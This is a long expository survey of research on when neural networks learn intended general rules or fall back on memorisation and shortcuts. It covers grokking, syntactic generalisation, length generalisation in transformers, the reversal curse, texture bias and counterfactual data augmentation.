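Recall fits the training tasks better than the general method does in regression, but it can't in arithmetic, because the general rule gets every training example right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 such sums. Networks trained on some of them first memorise the answers and do badly on the rest. Much later, with no change in the training data, they begin to answer the unseen sums correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

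Varma and colleagues explain why a network switches from memorising its training sums to using the general rule by comparing circuits, the parts of the network that carry out each method. One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, and weight decay favours efficient circuits. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every extra training sum, while the general circuit already handles new sums and stays as efficient as before. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient. Above that size, training eventually moves from memorising to the general rule, but the switch is delayed because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

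To measure how large a network's weights must be to memorise data, the researchers trained networks on random labels, which leave no general rule to learn. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence. Networks that relied almost entirely on the circuit for the general rule needed weights of the same size regardless of how large the dataset was.

The theory also predicted that networks could lose a general rule they had already learned, which nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule from all the sums and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop was sharp, and changing the strength of weight decay barely changed the subset size at which it occurred. Removing examples was enough to make the networks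 lose the rule, even though nothing in the subset contradicted it. The same thing happened on many other tasks.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six ended with clear partial generalisation, one of them with 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully.

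Longer training therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. In modular addition above the critical dataset size, it helps the general rule, which already fits the training data without errors that memorisation could correct. In regression, it can favour recall, because ridge regression always leaves some error on the pool of training tasks that recalling those tasks would avoid. When the intended rule fits the data perfectly, later training on a narrower dataset is a greater danger than longer training.

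The explanation depends on weight decay, but grokking also happens, more slowly, without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is therefore incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect.

### From small networks to large ones

Small experiments are good at isolating causes. They show that a network with enough capacity to memorise its training data can still generalise, that a network can end up with one solution because it learns another more slowly, and that removing data can make a network stop following a rule it has already learned. Large models could work the same way, but the thresholds for generalising won't be the same. In the small experiments, these ranged from 94 tasks to more than 16,000, and varied with prompt length, input dimension, weight decay strength and the random seed. Larger networks sometimes needed more tasks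 because they could memorise more easily.

Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text. A developer therefore can't check whether a language model's training data is above a threshold. Experiments on the diversity of instructions vary something similar, but with less control. According to Varma and colleagues, the sharp switch in arithmetic also depends on having no circuits that fall between memorising and the general rule. They expect language models to have many circuits that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. If so, the changes could be gradual.

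The new tasks in these experiments also come from the same distribution as the pool, so they test whether a network generalizes beyond its training tasks, but not whether it can handle tasks of a different kind. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which simplified transformers performed poorly when the input distribution changed, even with unlimited training data. Adding more tasks would not help either if they all shared an accidental feature, just as photographs from more toy factories don't help when every factory paints its cubes red.

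## Experiments on competing rules in grammar, algorithms and factual recall

A network that has learned the wrong general rule may still answer most new inputs correctly, so it is harder to detect than one that only recalls its training tasks and fails on new ones. To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers choose training data that fit two known rules, then test the network on inputs where the rules disagree.

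### Turning statements into questions

English speakers turn "my unicorn does move" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, the correct rule is to move the one that belongs to the main verb, while a rival rule is to move whichever comes first.

| Statement | Move the main auxiliary (intended) | Move the first auxiliary (rival) |
|---|---|---|
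| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

The second statement is centre-embedded, meaning a clause ("who doesn't sing") separates the subject from its verb. Only questions made from such statements distinguish the two rules.

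In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen left those questions out of training. Eight network designs that read sentences word by word learned the task, and six of them mostly moved the first auxiliary. In a second task, networks changed verbs from the past to the present tense, and the rival rule made each verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject. Every word-by-word design that learned this task followed the rival rule. Only a network built around the correct grammatical structure of each sentence preferred the intended rule in both tasks.

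The researchers then added training examples that distinguished the two rules. A network that processed sentences word by word had almost always moved the first auxiliary, but with these examples it moved the correct one every time. When the added examples followed the rival rule instead, the network built around grammatical structure learned that rule just as well. The network's design affected which rule it learned only when the training data fit both.

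Adding a second task helped much less. When McCoy and colleagues trained one network on both tasks and included distinguishing examples only for verb tense, it still formed over 90% of the test questions by the rival rule. Distinguishing examples for questions taught the network the intended rule for tense, but only when the sentences in both tasks contained auxiliaries. The researchers think this was because the question dataset happened to include statements such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which directly contradict the nearest-noun rule.

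### Centre-embedded sentences and distinct syntax trees

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that less direct evidence can be enough for a transformer to learn the intended rule. Their training questions all fit both rules, and they varied only a set of statements that the network had to copy unchanged. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each dataset. Without centre-embedded statements, none learned the intended rule for questions. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured it. All of them scored 100% on questions like those in training.

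The copied statements don't contradict "move the first auxiliary", because copying involves no movement. But these transformers also learned to predict each word of the statement as they read it. In "my unicorn that the dogs do see does move", agreement with the nearest noun would give "do" instead of "does" before "move". Qin and colleagues argue that matching each auxiliary to its subject is easier with a tree structure than with word order. A network that already represents the tree presumably needs few extra bits to find the main auxiliary.

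This may also explain why McCoy and colleagues got a different result, even though they trained their networks to copy statements that included centre-embedded ones. The networks read each whole statement before reproducing it, so they never had to predict its verbs from the preceding words alone. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned the intended rule only when trained to predict every word.

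Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome unpredictable. Replacing just 1% of the centre-embedded statements with simpler ones, in which clauses come only at the end, made the network considerably less likely to learn the intended rule. With 10% simpler statements, some runs settled on the intended rule, some settled on the rival, and others never settled. In the runs that never settled, accuracy on questions that distinguish the two rules rose and fell throughout training. Accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed perfect, so it could not be used to detect these differences.

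Qin and colleagues separately varied the number of distinct syntax trees, or grammatical skeletons, among the copied statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree. With 50,000 centre-embedded statements, the results depended on the number of trees:

- With fewer than five trees, training was stable, but the networks applied the intended rule only to structures close to those they had copied.
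- With 5 to 20 trees, many runs were unstable.
- With 50 or more trees, the networks reliably settled on the intended rule.

The researchers repeated this with a dataset in which 99% of the statements were the simpler kind, varying the trees in the remaining 1%. The same three stages appeared, except that with many trees the networks settled on the rival rule. More trees made networks more likely to learn a general rule, but the kind of sentence determined which rule they learned, a difference that counting trees alone would have missed.

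### The RASP-Generalization Conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed conditions under which a transformer trained on short inputs should also handle longer ones. Their RASP-Generalization Conjecture covers tasks with an exact procedure, such as addition, and has three conditions:

1. Realizability: a single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can produce the correct next symbol for inputs of every length.
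2. Simplicity: a program in a language called RASP-L can express this solution.
3. Diversity: the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program gives the right answers on the training distribution but wrong answers elsewhere.

The third condition is the strategy of contradicting every simpler rival, with simplicity measured by the length of a RASP-L program.

RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can apply the same operation at every position in the input, or collect information at each position from earlier positions that meet some condition, as attention does. RASP-L forbids loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. But the program runs again for each new output symbol, so it can use its earlier output as memory.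 RASP-L also forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input, because a network that learns to do this for 20 symbols may fail for 50.

### Counting and the range of training lengths

In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must output 2, 3, 4, 5 and a stop symbol. A short RASP-L program can do this by copying the first number, adding one at each step and stopping when it reaches the second number.

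Zhou and colleagues trained networks on sequences of every length from 1 up to some maximum. The numbers ranged from 0 to 155 regardless of the maximum, so longer test sequences contained no unfamiliar numbers. Networks trained on lengths up to 50 counted almost perfectly at length 100. Those trained on lengths up to 60 or more were nearly perfect up to 150, the longest length tested.

Training on sequences of a single length produced no generalisation to other lengths. If every training sequence has 50 numbers, "stop after 50 numbers" fits the data as well as "stop at the second number". Even one sequence of a different length contradicts the first rule.

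Sometimes a network learns the intended rule without any distinguishing examples. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to answer yes only if all 20 of its inputs were 1. In training, the last five inputs were always 1, so a rule that ignored them also fit the training data. In tests where one of those five was 0, the transformer always answered correctly. Searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, and ignoring the last five positions would make the program more complicated. The researchers note that simpler networks without attention don't behave this way, so the need for distinguishing examples here depends on the architecture.

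### Changing the format or the data

Addition and parity (deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s) have no simple RASP-L program in their usual form. Networks did no better than chance on either task when test inputs were at least five symbols longer than the training inputs. Zhou and colleagues then changed how the tasks were written.

For addition, they put matching letters in front of digits with the same place value, so the network could find the digits to add without calculating positions. They also had it write the answer from right to left, as people do on paper, so each carry depended only on the previous step. The hardest test used 50-digit sums with a carry running through the entire number. Most networks solved these perfectly once the training sums went beyond 40 digits.

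For parity, the network wrote after each 1 whether the count so far was even or odd. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols were then perfect at length 50. These changes worked by simplifying the intended rule. Intermediate steps don't always simplify it. When the task was to find the most common symbol in a list, one natural-looking way of writing out the steps lowered accuracy.

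Another experiment changed the mix of training sums instead. Networks that wrote answers from left to right, with the matching letters, failed on long carries when trained on randomly chosen numbers, which rarely produce them. A pair of digits passes on a carry from its right only if the digits add up to exactly 9, as 10 of the 100 possible pairs do. So a program that looks only four places to the right gets the carry into a digit wrong at most 1 time in 10,000. Zhou and colleagues chose the length of the carry first, with all lengths equally likely, and then picked numbers to match. Networks trained on these sums could handle long carries in longer numbers, even when writing from left to right.

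In these experiments, the researchers knew which examples were missing, but they acknowledge that they can't predict in general what diversity a task needs, because finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable. In most of their experiments, they varied only the range of lengths.

### Later tests of the conjecture

Later work mostly uses C-RASP, the counting language from the proofs about training length, because it is more precisely defined. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as highly predictive of whether transformers can extend a task to longer inputs. They tend to succeed on tasks that C-RASP can express and fail on tasks it can't. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives two standard examples of failure, parity and a "flip-flop" task that requires remembering the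 most recent important symbol while ignoring any filler after it.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on a range of languages, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages within C-RASP and fell with length for those outside it. But the averages across random seeds include only the five best runs for each language, all of which had scored 100% on strings of lengths seen in training. The averages are therefore better evidence of what transformers can learn from this data than of how often they learn it.

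The known exception is parity with a limit on the number of relevant symbols, which C-RASP can express but transformers fail to extend to longer inputs. Zetzsche and colleagues give a program for this task that lists every allowed even number, so its length grows in proportion to the limit. The program for "more than *k* copies" only has to write down *k*, which takes seven binary digits when *k* is 100. They prove that no program for limited parity is that compact. The exception therefore counts against the claim that any C-RASP program is enough, but not against the original idea that the program must be short.

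These tests mainly concern the simplicity condition. Designers can use them to identify tasks that a transformer is unlikely to learn from any practical amount of varied data, but not to determine how much variation the other tasks need.

### New combinations of colour and shape

In the colour experiment by del Río and colleagues, variation didn't fully contradict the rival rule. Using 216 colours instead of eight still greatly improved the network's accuracy on colour-and-shape combinations missing from its training pictures.

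Two other changes helped less, with gains of up to 15 points each. One limited each picture to three colours while keeping the full range across the dataset, but this made the network worse at naming colours. The other randomly shifted the hues in each picture. A large shift can presumably give a cube a colour that only cylinders otherwise have in the training set, so some shifted pictures may work as distinguishing examples.

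The researchers also varied how many colours appeared on both cubes and cylinders. A colour that appears on both contradicts any rule that infers shape from colour alone. They measured the connection between colour and shape by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Accuracy on the missing combinations was higher when mutual information was lower, with a correlation of −0.79. But among datasets with similar mutual information, those with more colours still had higher accuracy, so the benefit of extra colours did not come only from weakening the connection between colour and shape.

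As in some of the task-diversity experiments, limited capacity does not explain the network's switch away from memorisation. If the network had switched because it ran out of room to memorise combinations, a smaller network should have generalised better with eight colours, but it did worse. Enlarging the network trained on 216 colours improved its accuracy.

### Restating facts in different ways

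Language models can also learn a fact in a form they can't use later. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the networks to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

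| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The networks trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but they could not use the facts to answer questions, even when they were larger or made as many as 1,350 passes through the data.

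To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts from a network's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the network had been trained on one biography per person, in the standard order, a classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the biography named it. By then the network had read the person's birth date, birthplace, university and subject. It seems to have learned something like "the person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta", which is useless when a question gives only the name. The network did better on birth dates, answering 33% of those questions correctly, because the birth date came straight after the name.

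The intended rule links each fact to the person's name. Shuffling the sentences contradicts the rival rule, which relies on earlier facts, because the employer sentence sometimes comes first, when the network has seen only the name. One shuffled biography per person doesn't help, because each person's facts still appear in only one order. With five shuffled biographies per person, the networks linked facts to names much earlier in the text. When both wording and order varied, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

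Training on varied biographies of some people also made the networks much better at answering questions about people with only one biography each. Adding questions about half of the people to the original training raised accuracy on questions about the other half to 86.6%, even with a single biography per person. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that these networks first learned from the questions and only later connected this knowledge to the biographies, which they compare to studying to pass a test.

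### The reversal curse

Restating a fact many times can still leave out the variation that matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order. The model could then answer new questions in that order, but not in reverse:

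| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description that had followed a name in the training data, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and a larger dataset did not help. Including facts about other people in both orders did not help either, although a model could have learned from them that such statements are reversible. This differs from the biography experiments, where varied data about some people helped with others.

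A model trained to predict the next word can fit all 30 paraphrases by learning to produce the description from the name. It never has to produce the name from the description, so the paraphrases don't contradict a one-way rule. Berglund and colleagues similarly suggest that each update helps the model predict what comes next without preparing it to predict earlier words from later ones. Models can easily reverse the fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem isn't an inability to reason about the statement.

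Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

A larger dataset reduces the problem only if it contains the reverse order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that even trillions of words don't include every fact in both orders, because most names and facts appear rarely. They train models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the ordinary way.

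More recent work supports the view that word order is the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in a controlled study that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. It also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, are less sensitive to the order of facts. The curse is therefore avoidable, but ordinary left-to-right training doesn't reliably teach a model the reverse of a fact it has seen in only one order.

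Anyone who adds reversed statements also has to make sure they are true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. "Every cube is a toy" does not imply that every toy is a cube, and a model trained on both sentences would learn something false.

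## Attempts to remove shortcuts from image and text datasets

In the controlled experiments, researchers built the rival rule into the data, so they knew which examples would contradict it. With photographs and ordinary text, they have to guess what the shortcuts are. Several attempts to remove shortcuts raised accuracy on new kinds of input, but later studies often found that the gain had a different cause from the one the designers intended, or that the change had strengthened another shortcut.

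### Repainting photographs in random styles

ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the standard training set for image networks. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on it recognise objects by texture instead of shape. They made pictures that gave one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

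To break the link between texture and category, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly keeps the outlines but replaces textures such as fur or metal with brushwork unrelated to the category. They checked the result with a network that processes only patches nine pixels wide and can't combine them into a shape. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of repainted ones, even after training on repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79% on the same test. On the pictures with conflicting cues, it chose the category that matched the shape 81% of the time.

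Training on both ordinary and repainted photographs also helped the network handle 13 of 15 kinds of distortion it had not been trained on, such as noise, fog and snow. A standard measure of its errors fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the shape-based rule, since noise and weather disturb textures more than outlines.

Training only on repainted pictures also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.1% with normal training to 60.2%, because texture is often real evidence of what an object is. The best accuracy, 76.7%, came from training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. But *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that a network trained on repainted pictures went back to relying on texture once it was fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet, which no longer contradicted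 the texture rule. After fine-tuning, 79.7% of its answers followed texture.

### Shape or variety

Repainting contradicts the texture rule, but it also shows the network many more kinds of picture. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from photographs and have neither texture nor variety of style. The table shows how networks answered 100 pictures with conflicting cues, and how well they classified distorted photographs. All the networks in the table also trained on ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet categories.

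| Added training pictures | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Accuracy on distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Adding edge maps to the training data made the network use shape far more often but slightly lowered its accuracy on distorted photographs. Among the networks trained with added pictures, the most robust one used shape the least. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

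Their claim that edge maps produce a *stronger* shape bias than repainting depends on how the bias is measured. The usual score, which divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers, is 75% for edge maps and 94% for repainted photographs. By either measure, the network trained on edge maps used shape much more than the ordinary network but was no more robust.

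Another of their experiments suggests that a normally trained network learns features that survive blurring but gives them little weight. They used blurred pictures to adjust only the few parameters that rescale the network's internal signals, and its accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43.0% to 77.3%.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Versions that relied more on shape did worse on ordinary test photographs, and reliance on shape did not predict performance across the other kinds of test.

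Recent work mostly uses repainting to add variety. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) studied networks that label every region of a street scene or similar image. It found that a convolutional network trained on pictures in a single style was about as robust as one trained on the originals, while repainting only parts of each picture, in several styles, improved robustness significantly. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) repainted computer-generated training pictures and set new records for accuracy on distorted versions of several small image datasets. On one of these datasets, repainting about half of the generated pictures worked best.

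### Disagreement over the texture test

Researchers now also dispute the original diagnosis of texture bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test pictures spread the second object's texture over the whole background, which gives texture an advantage, and that the "textures" often contain pieces of outline. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives more examples of texture cues that contain outlines.

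Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for people. With a newer training procedure, the network kept 62%.

This comparison is also flawed, because shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They measured how well a fixed set of simple image statistics still separated the categories after each change, then compared blurring with warping when both had reduced that separation equally. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which supports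 the original view that texture matters more. But blurring also weakens edges, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate texture.

Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A network can prefer texture when texture and shape conflict, and still need local shape to recognise ordinary photographs. The dispute shows that dataset designers can spend years trying to remove a shortcut before researchers agree on how much networks rely on it.

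### Editing texts to flip their labels

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found a way to create distinguishing examples without first listing the shortcuts. They paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive ones as negative, without making unnecessary changes. The editors only needed to know what makes a review positive. An edited review has the opposite label but is still about the same film, with the same plot and genre. Like the large blue cube and the large blue ball, the two versions together contradict any rule based only on what they share.

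The researchers collected edits of 1,707 training reviews. Each edit took about five minutes and cost about 65 cents. The table compares BERT, an early pretrained language model, with a simple classifier that weighs individual words.

| Training data | Word classifier, original reviews | Word classifier, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
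| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Adding one edited version of each original review improved accuracy on edited reviews much more than training on eleven times as many ordinary reviews did. With the edits included, words such as "romantic" and "horror" also stopped predicting the label. The edited test reviews in the table came from the same editing process as the training ones, and that process left traces, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Accuracy on Amazon product reviews is therefore more informative. BERT scored 85.1% on them after training on pairs of original and edited reviews, and 80.0% after training on the same number of ordinary reviews.

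Kaushik and colleagues did the same for natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, a standard dataset, a network that saw only the hypotheses could label 69% of them correctly, even though the correct label depends on the premise. The edited data paired the same hypothesis with different premises and labels. A hypothesis-only network trained on a mixture of original and edited pairs was only 44% accurate.

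### Edits that are too much alike

Other researchers soon questioned whether the edits were worth the effort. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited inference examples improved accuracy on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. In some cases the edits made networks less accurate on examples designed to expose shortcuts.

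*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explained why. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "the two children are eating something" to "the two children are drinking something". The pair shows that the verb matters, but "two" appears under both labels, so it looks irrelevant. A network may learn to ignore numbers and then miss the contradiction in "the three children are eating something". Such edits discourage the network from using shortcuts, but also from using any valid evidence the editor left unchanged. Joshi and He proved that, for a simple linear model, editing too little of the valid evidence can be worse than not editing at all.

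They then sorted real edits into types and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, the insertion-trained model scored 55.0% and the model trained on ordinary examples scored 69.3%. Mixing more types of edit into the same 1,400 examples raised accuracy on a different inference dataset. Collecting more edits without adding variety did not have the same effect, and ordinary data did better beyond about 2,000 examples.

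The edits also strengthened a known shortcut. Workers often produced a contradiction by inserting "not" or "no", so negation words predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the original. On test examples where a negation word appeared without a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

### Edits written by language models

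Language models have made edits easy to produce, so later work concentrates on making them varied and correct. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites instead of minimal edits, and in some settings these improved sentiment classification more than edits by people did.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched SNLI for two-word phrases that predict a label. "Nobody is", for example, appeared 1,784 times in contradictions and never with another label. A language model rewrote the premise but not the hypothesis, so that each phrase appeared equally often with a different label, and other models checked the results. A small network got both versions right in 81.0% of pairs, up from 63.5%, and lost only about one point of accuracy on ordinary examples.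 The test pairs came from the same pipeline and contained the same kinds of phrase, so the improvement shows that the repair worked on the shortcuts it targeted, but not that the network had learned to compare the sentences in general.

The quality of edits matters as well as their number. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports results on identifying the opinion a review expresses about one aspect of a product. Training without edits gave a score of 62.8 on edited test pairs. Training with edits that swapped words from a fixed list barely changed the score (64.1), while training with edits that passed a validity check raised it to 74.6.

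Developers have begun to apply the method to preference models, which score chatbot answers in place of human judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons. Further training on pairs that marked the rewritten answer as worse reduced this to 32.5%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that editing an answer's quality can accidentally change its style too. Its method adds training pairs labelled as ties, such as two answers to a question that neither addresses, so that the model learns not to reward style alone.

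### Word order in inference tasks

When designers know the shortcut, a few well-chosen examples can greatly reduce a network's reliance on it. Networks trained for natural language inference often predict that a hypothesis follows from the premise if it uses the same words. For example, they predict that "the actor saw the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer saw the actor". Ordinary inference datasets contain few pairs that contradict this rule.

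In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) generated such pairs by swapping the subject and object of sentences from the training set. They added at most about 1,200 examples to a dataset of roughly 393,000. BERT's accuracy on test cases that depend on word order rose from 28% to 73%, without lowering its accuracy on the ordinary test set. The improvement extended beyond the construction they had used, which suggests that BERT already represented sentence structure but needed training examples that required using it.

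The general-purpose edits did not produce a similar improvement. Joshi and He found that in the edited data, the hypothesis followed from the premise in an even larger share of the pairs with high word overlap. Models trained on this data got fewer than 10% of the misleading overlap cases right. The comparison between the two repairs is inexact because the experiments used different datasets and models, and accuracy on this test varies widely between training runs that differ only in random seed. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the idea that examples help when they contradict the specific rule a network is using.

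### Pooling X-rays from several hospitals

Adding a new source of data can make a network do worse on some groups, although nobody has to guess the shortcut, as they do when editing data. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnoses. In 43% of cases, a network trained on two hospitals did worse on its worst-performing group of patients than a network trained on one of them. This happened even though the second hospital's data made the training set more like the test set, which included patients from both hospitals.

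The cause was a correlation that existed in neither hospital alone. Suppose two hospitals contribute these scans (the numbers are invented):

| Hospital | Scans | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| B | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Both | 20,000 | 4,500 | 15,500 | 22.5% |

A network trained only on Hospital A gains nothing by recognising the hospital, because every scan comes from there. In the pooled data, the odds of pneumonia are almost 13 times as high for a scan from Hospital B as for one from Hospital A, and a label or the scanner's characteristic contrast can identify the hospital. If the lungs in a scan favour pneumonia by five to one, combining this with the rates in the table gives a probability of 21% at Hospital A and 77% at Hospital B. With a cut-off of 50%, a network that uses the hospital would classify only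 the Hospital B patient as having pneumonia, even though both patients' lungs look the same.

Recognising the hospital lowers the average error on this data, so ordinary training encourages it once each hospital supplies enough scans for the reduction in error to outweigh the bits needed to describe that hospital. But it makes predictions worse for sick patients at Hospital A and healthy patients at Hospital B.

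Designers can remove the correlation by giving both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, but lowering Hospital B's rate to 5% without new scans means discarding about 3,700 of its 4,000 pneumonia cases. Compton and colleagues found that this kind of balancing improved results in some cases but not reliably. Adding sources therefore helps only if each label is equally common in all of them, or if the network can't easily tell them apart.

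### Several shortcuts at once

In the toy example, a learner switches to size when it can no longer use colour. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in realistic pictures. The intended task was to distinguish city cars from country cars by their bodies. Both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a fire hydrant, matched the car type in 95% of training pictures. Many methods for suppressing one shortcut made networks rely more on the other.

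They also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet that researchers had missed during years of work on texture and backgrounds. Many of its photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Pasting such a watermark onto other photographs made nearly every modern network they tested more likely to predict "carton", including large models trained on other data. Their own remedy trains a separate final layer for each type of shortcut and combines the layers. It avoided the trade-off in their tests, but designers have to know the types of shortcut in advance.

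Teney and colleagues had tried to avoid that requirement. They trained many classifiers on the same data and penalised any two that responded to the same changes in the input, so each had to predict the labels in a different way. On the pictures made of four parts, this uncovered features that standard training ignored. Someone still has to choose among the classifiers using outside information, such as a small set of out-of-distribution examples. That may be easier than collecting a whole training set without shortcuts, because the designers only have to recognise a good rule instead of anticipating every bad one.

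### Variety in web-scale image data

Developers can also collect a very large dataset instead of repairing an existing one, and hope it is varied enough to include counterexamples to most shortcuts. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. It lost much less accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet when the test images changed, for example from photographs to sketches.

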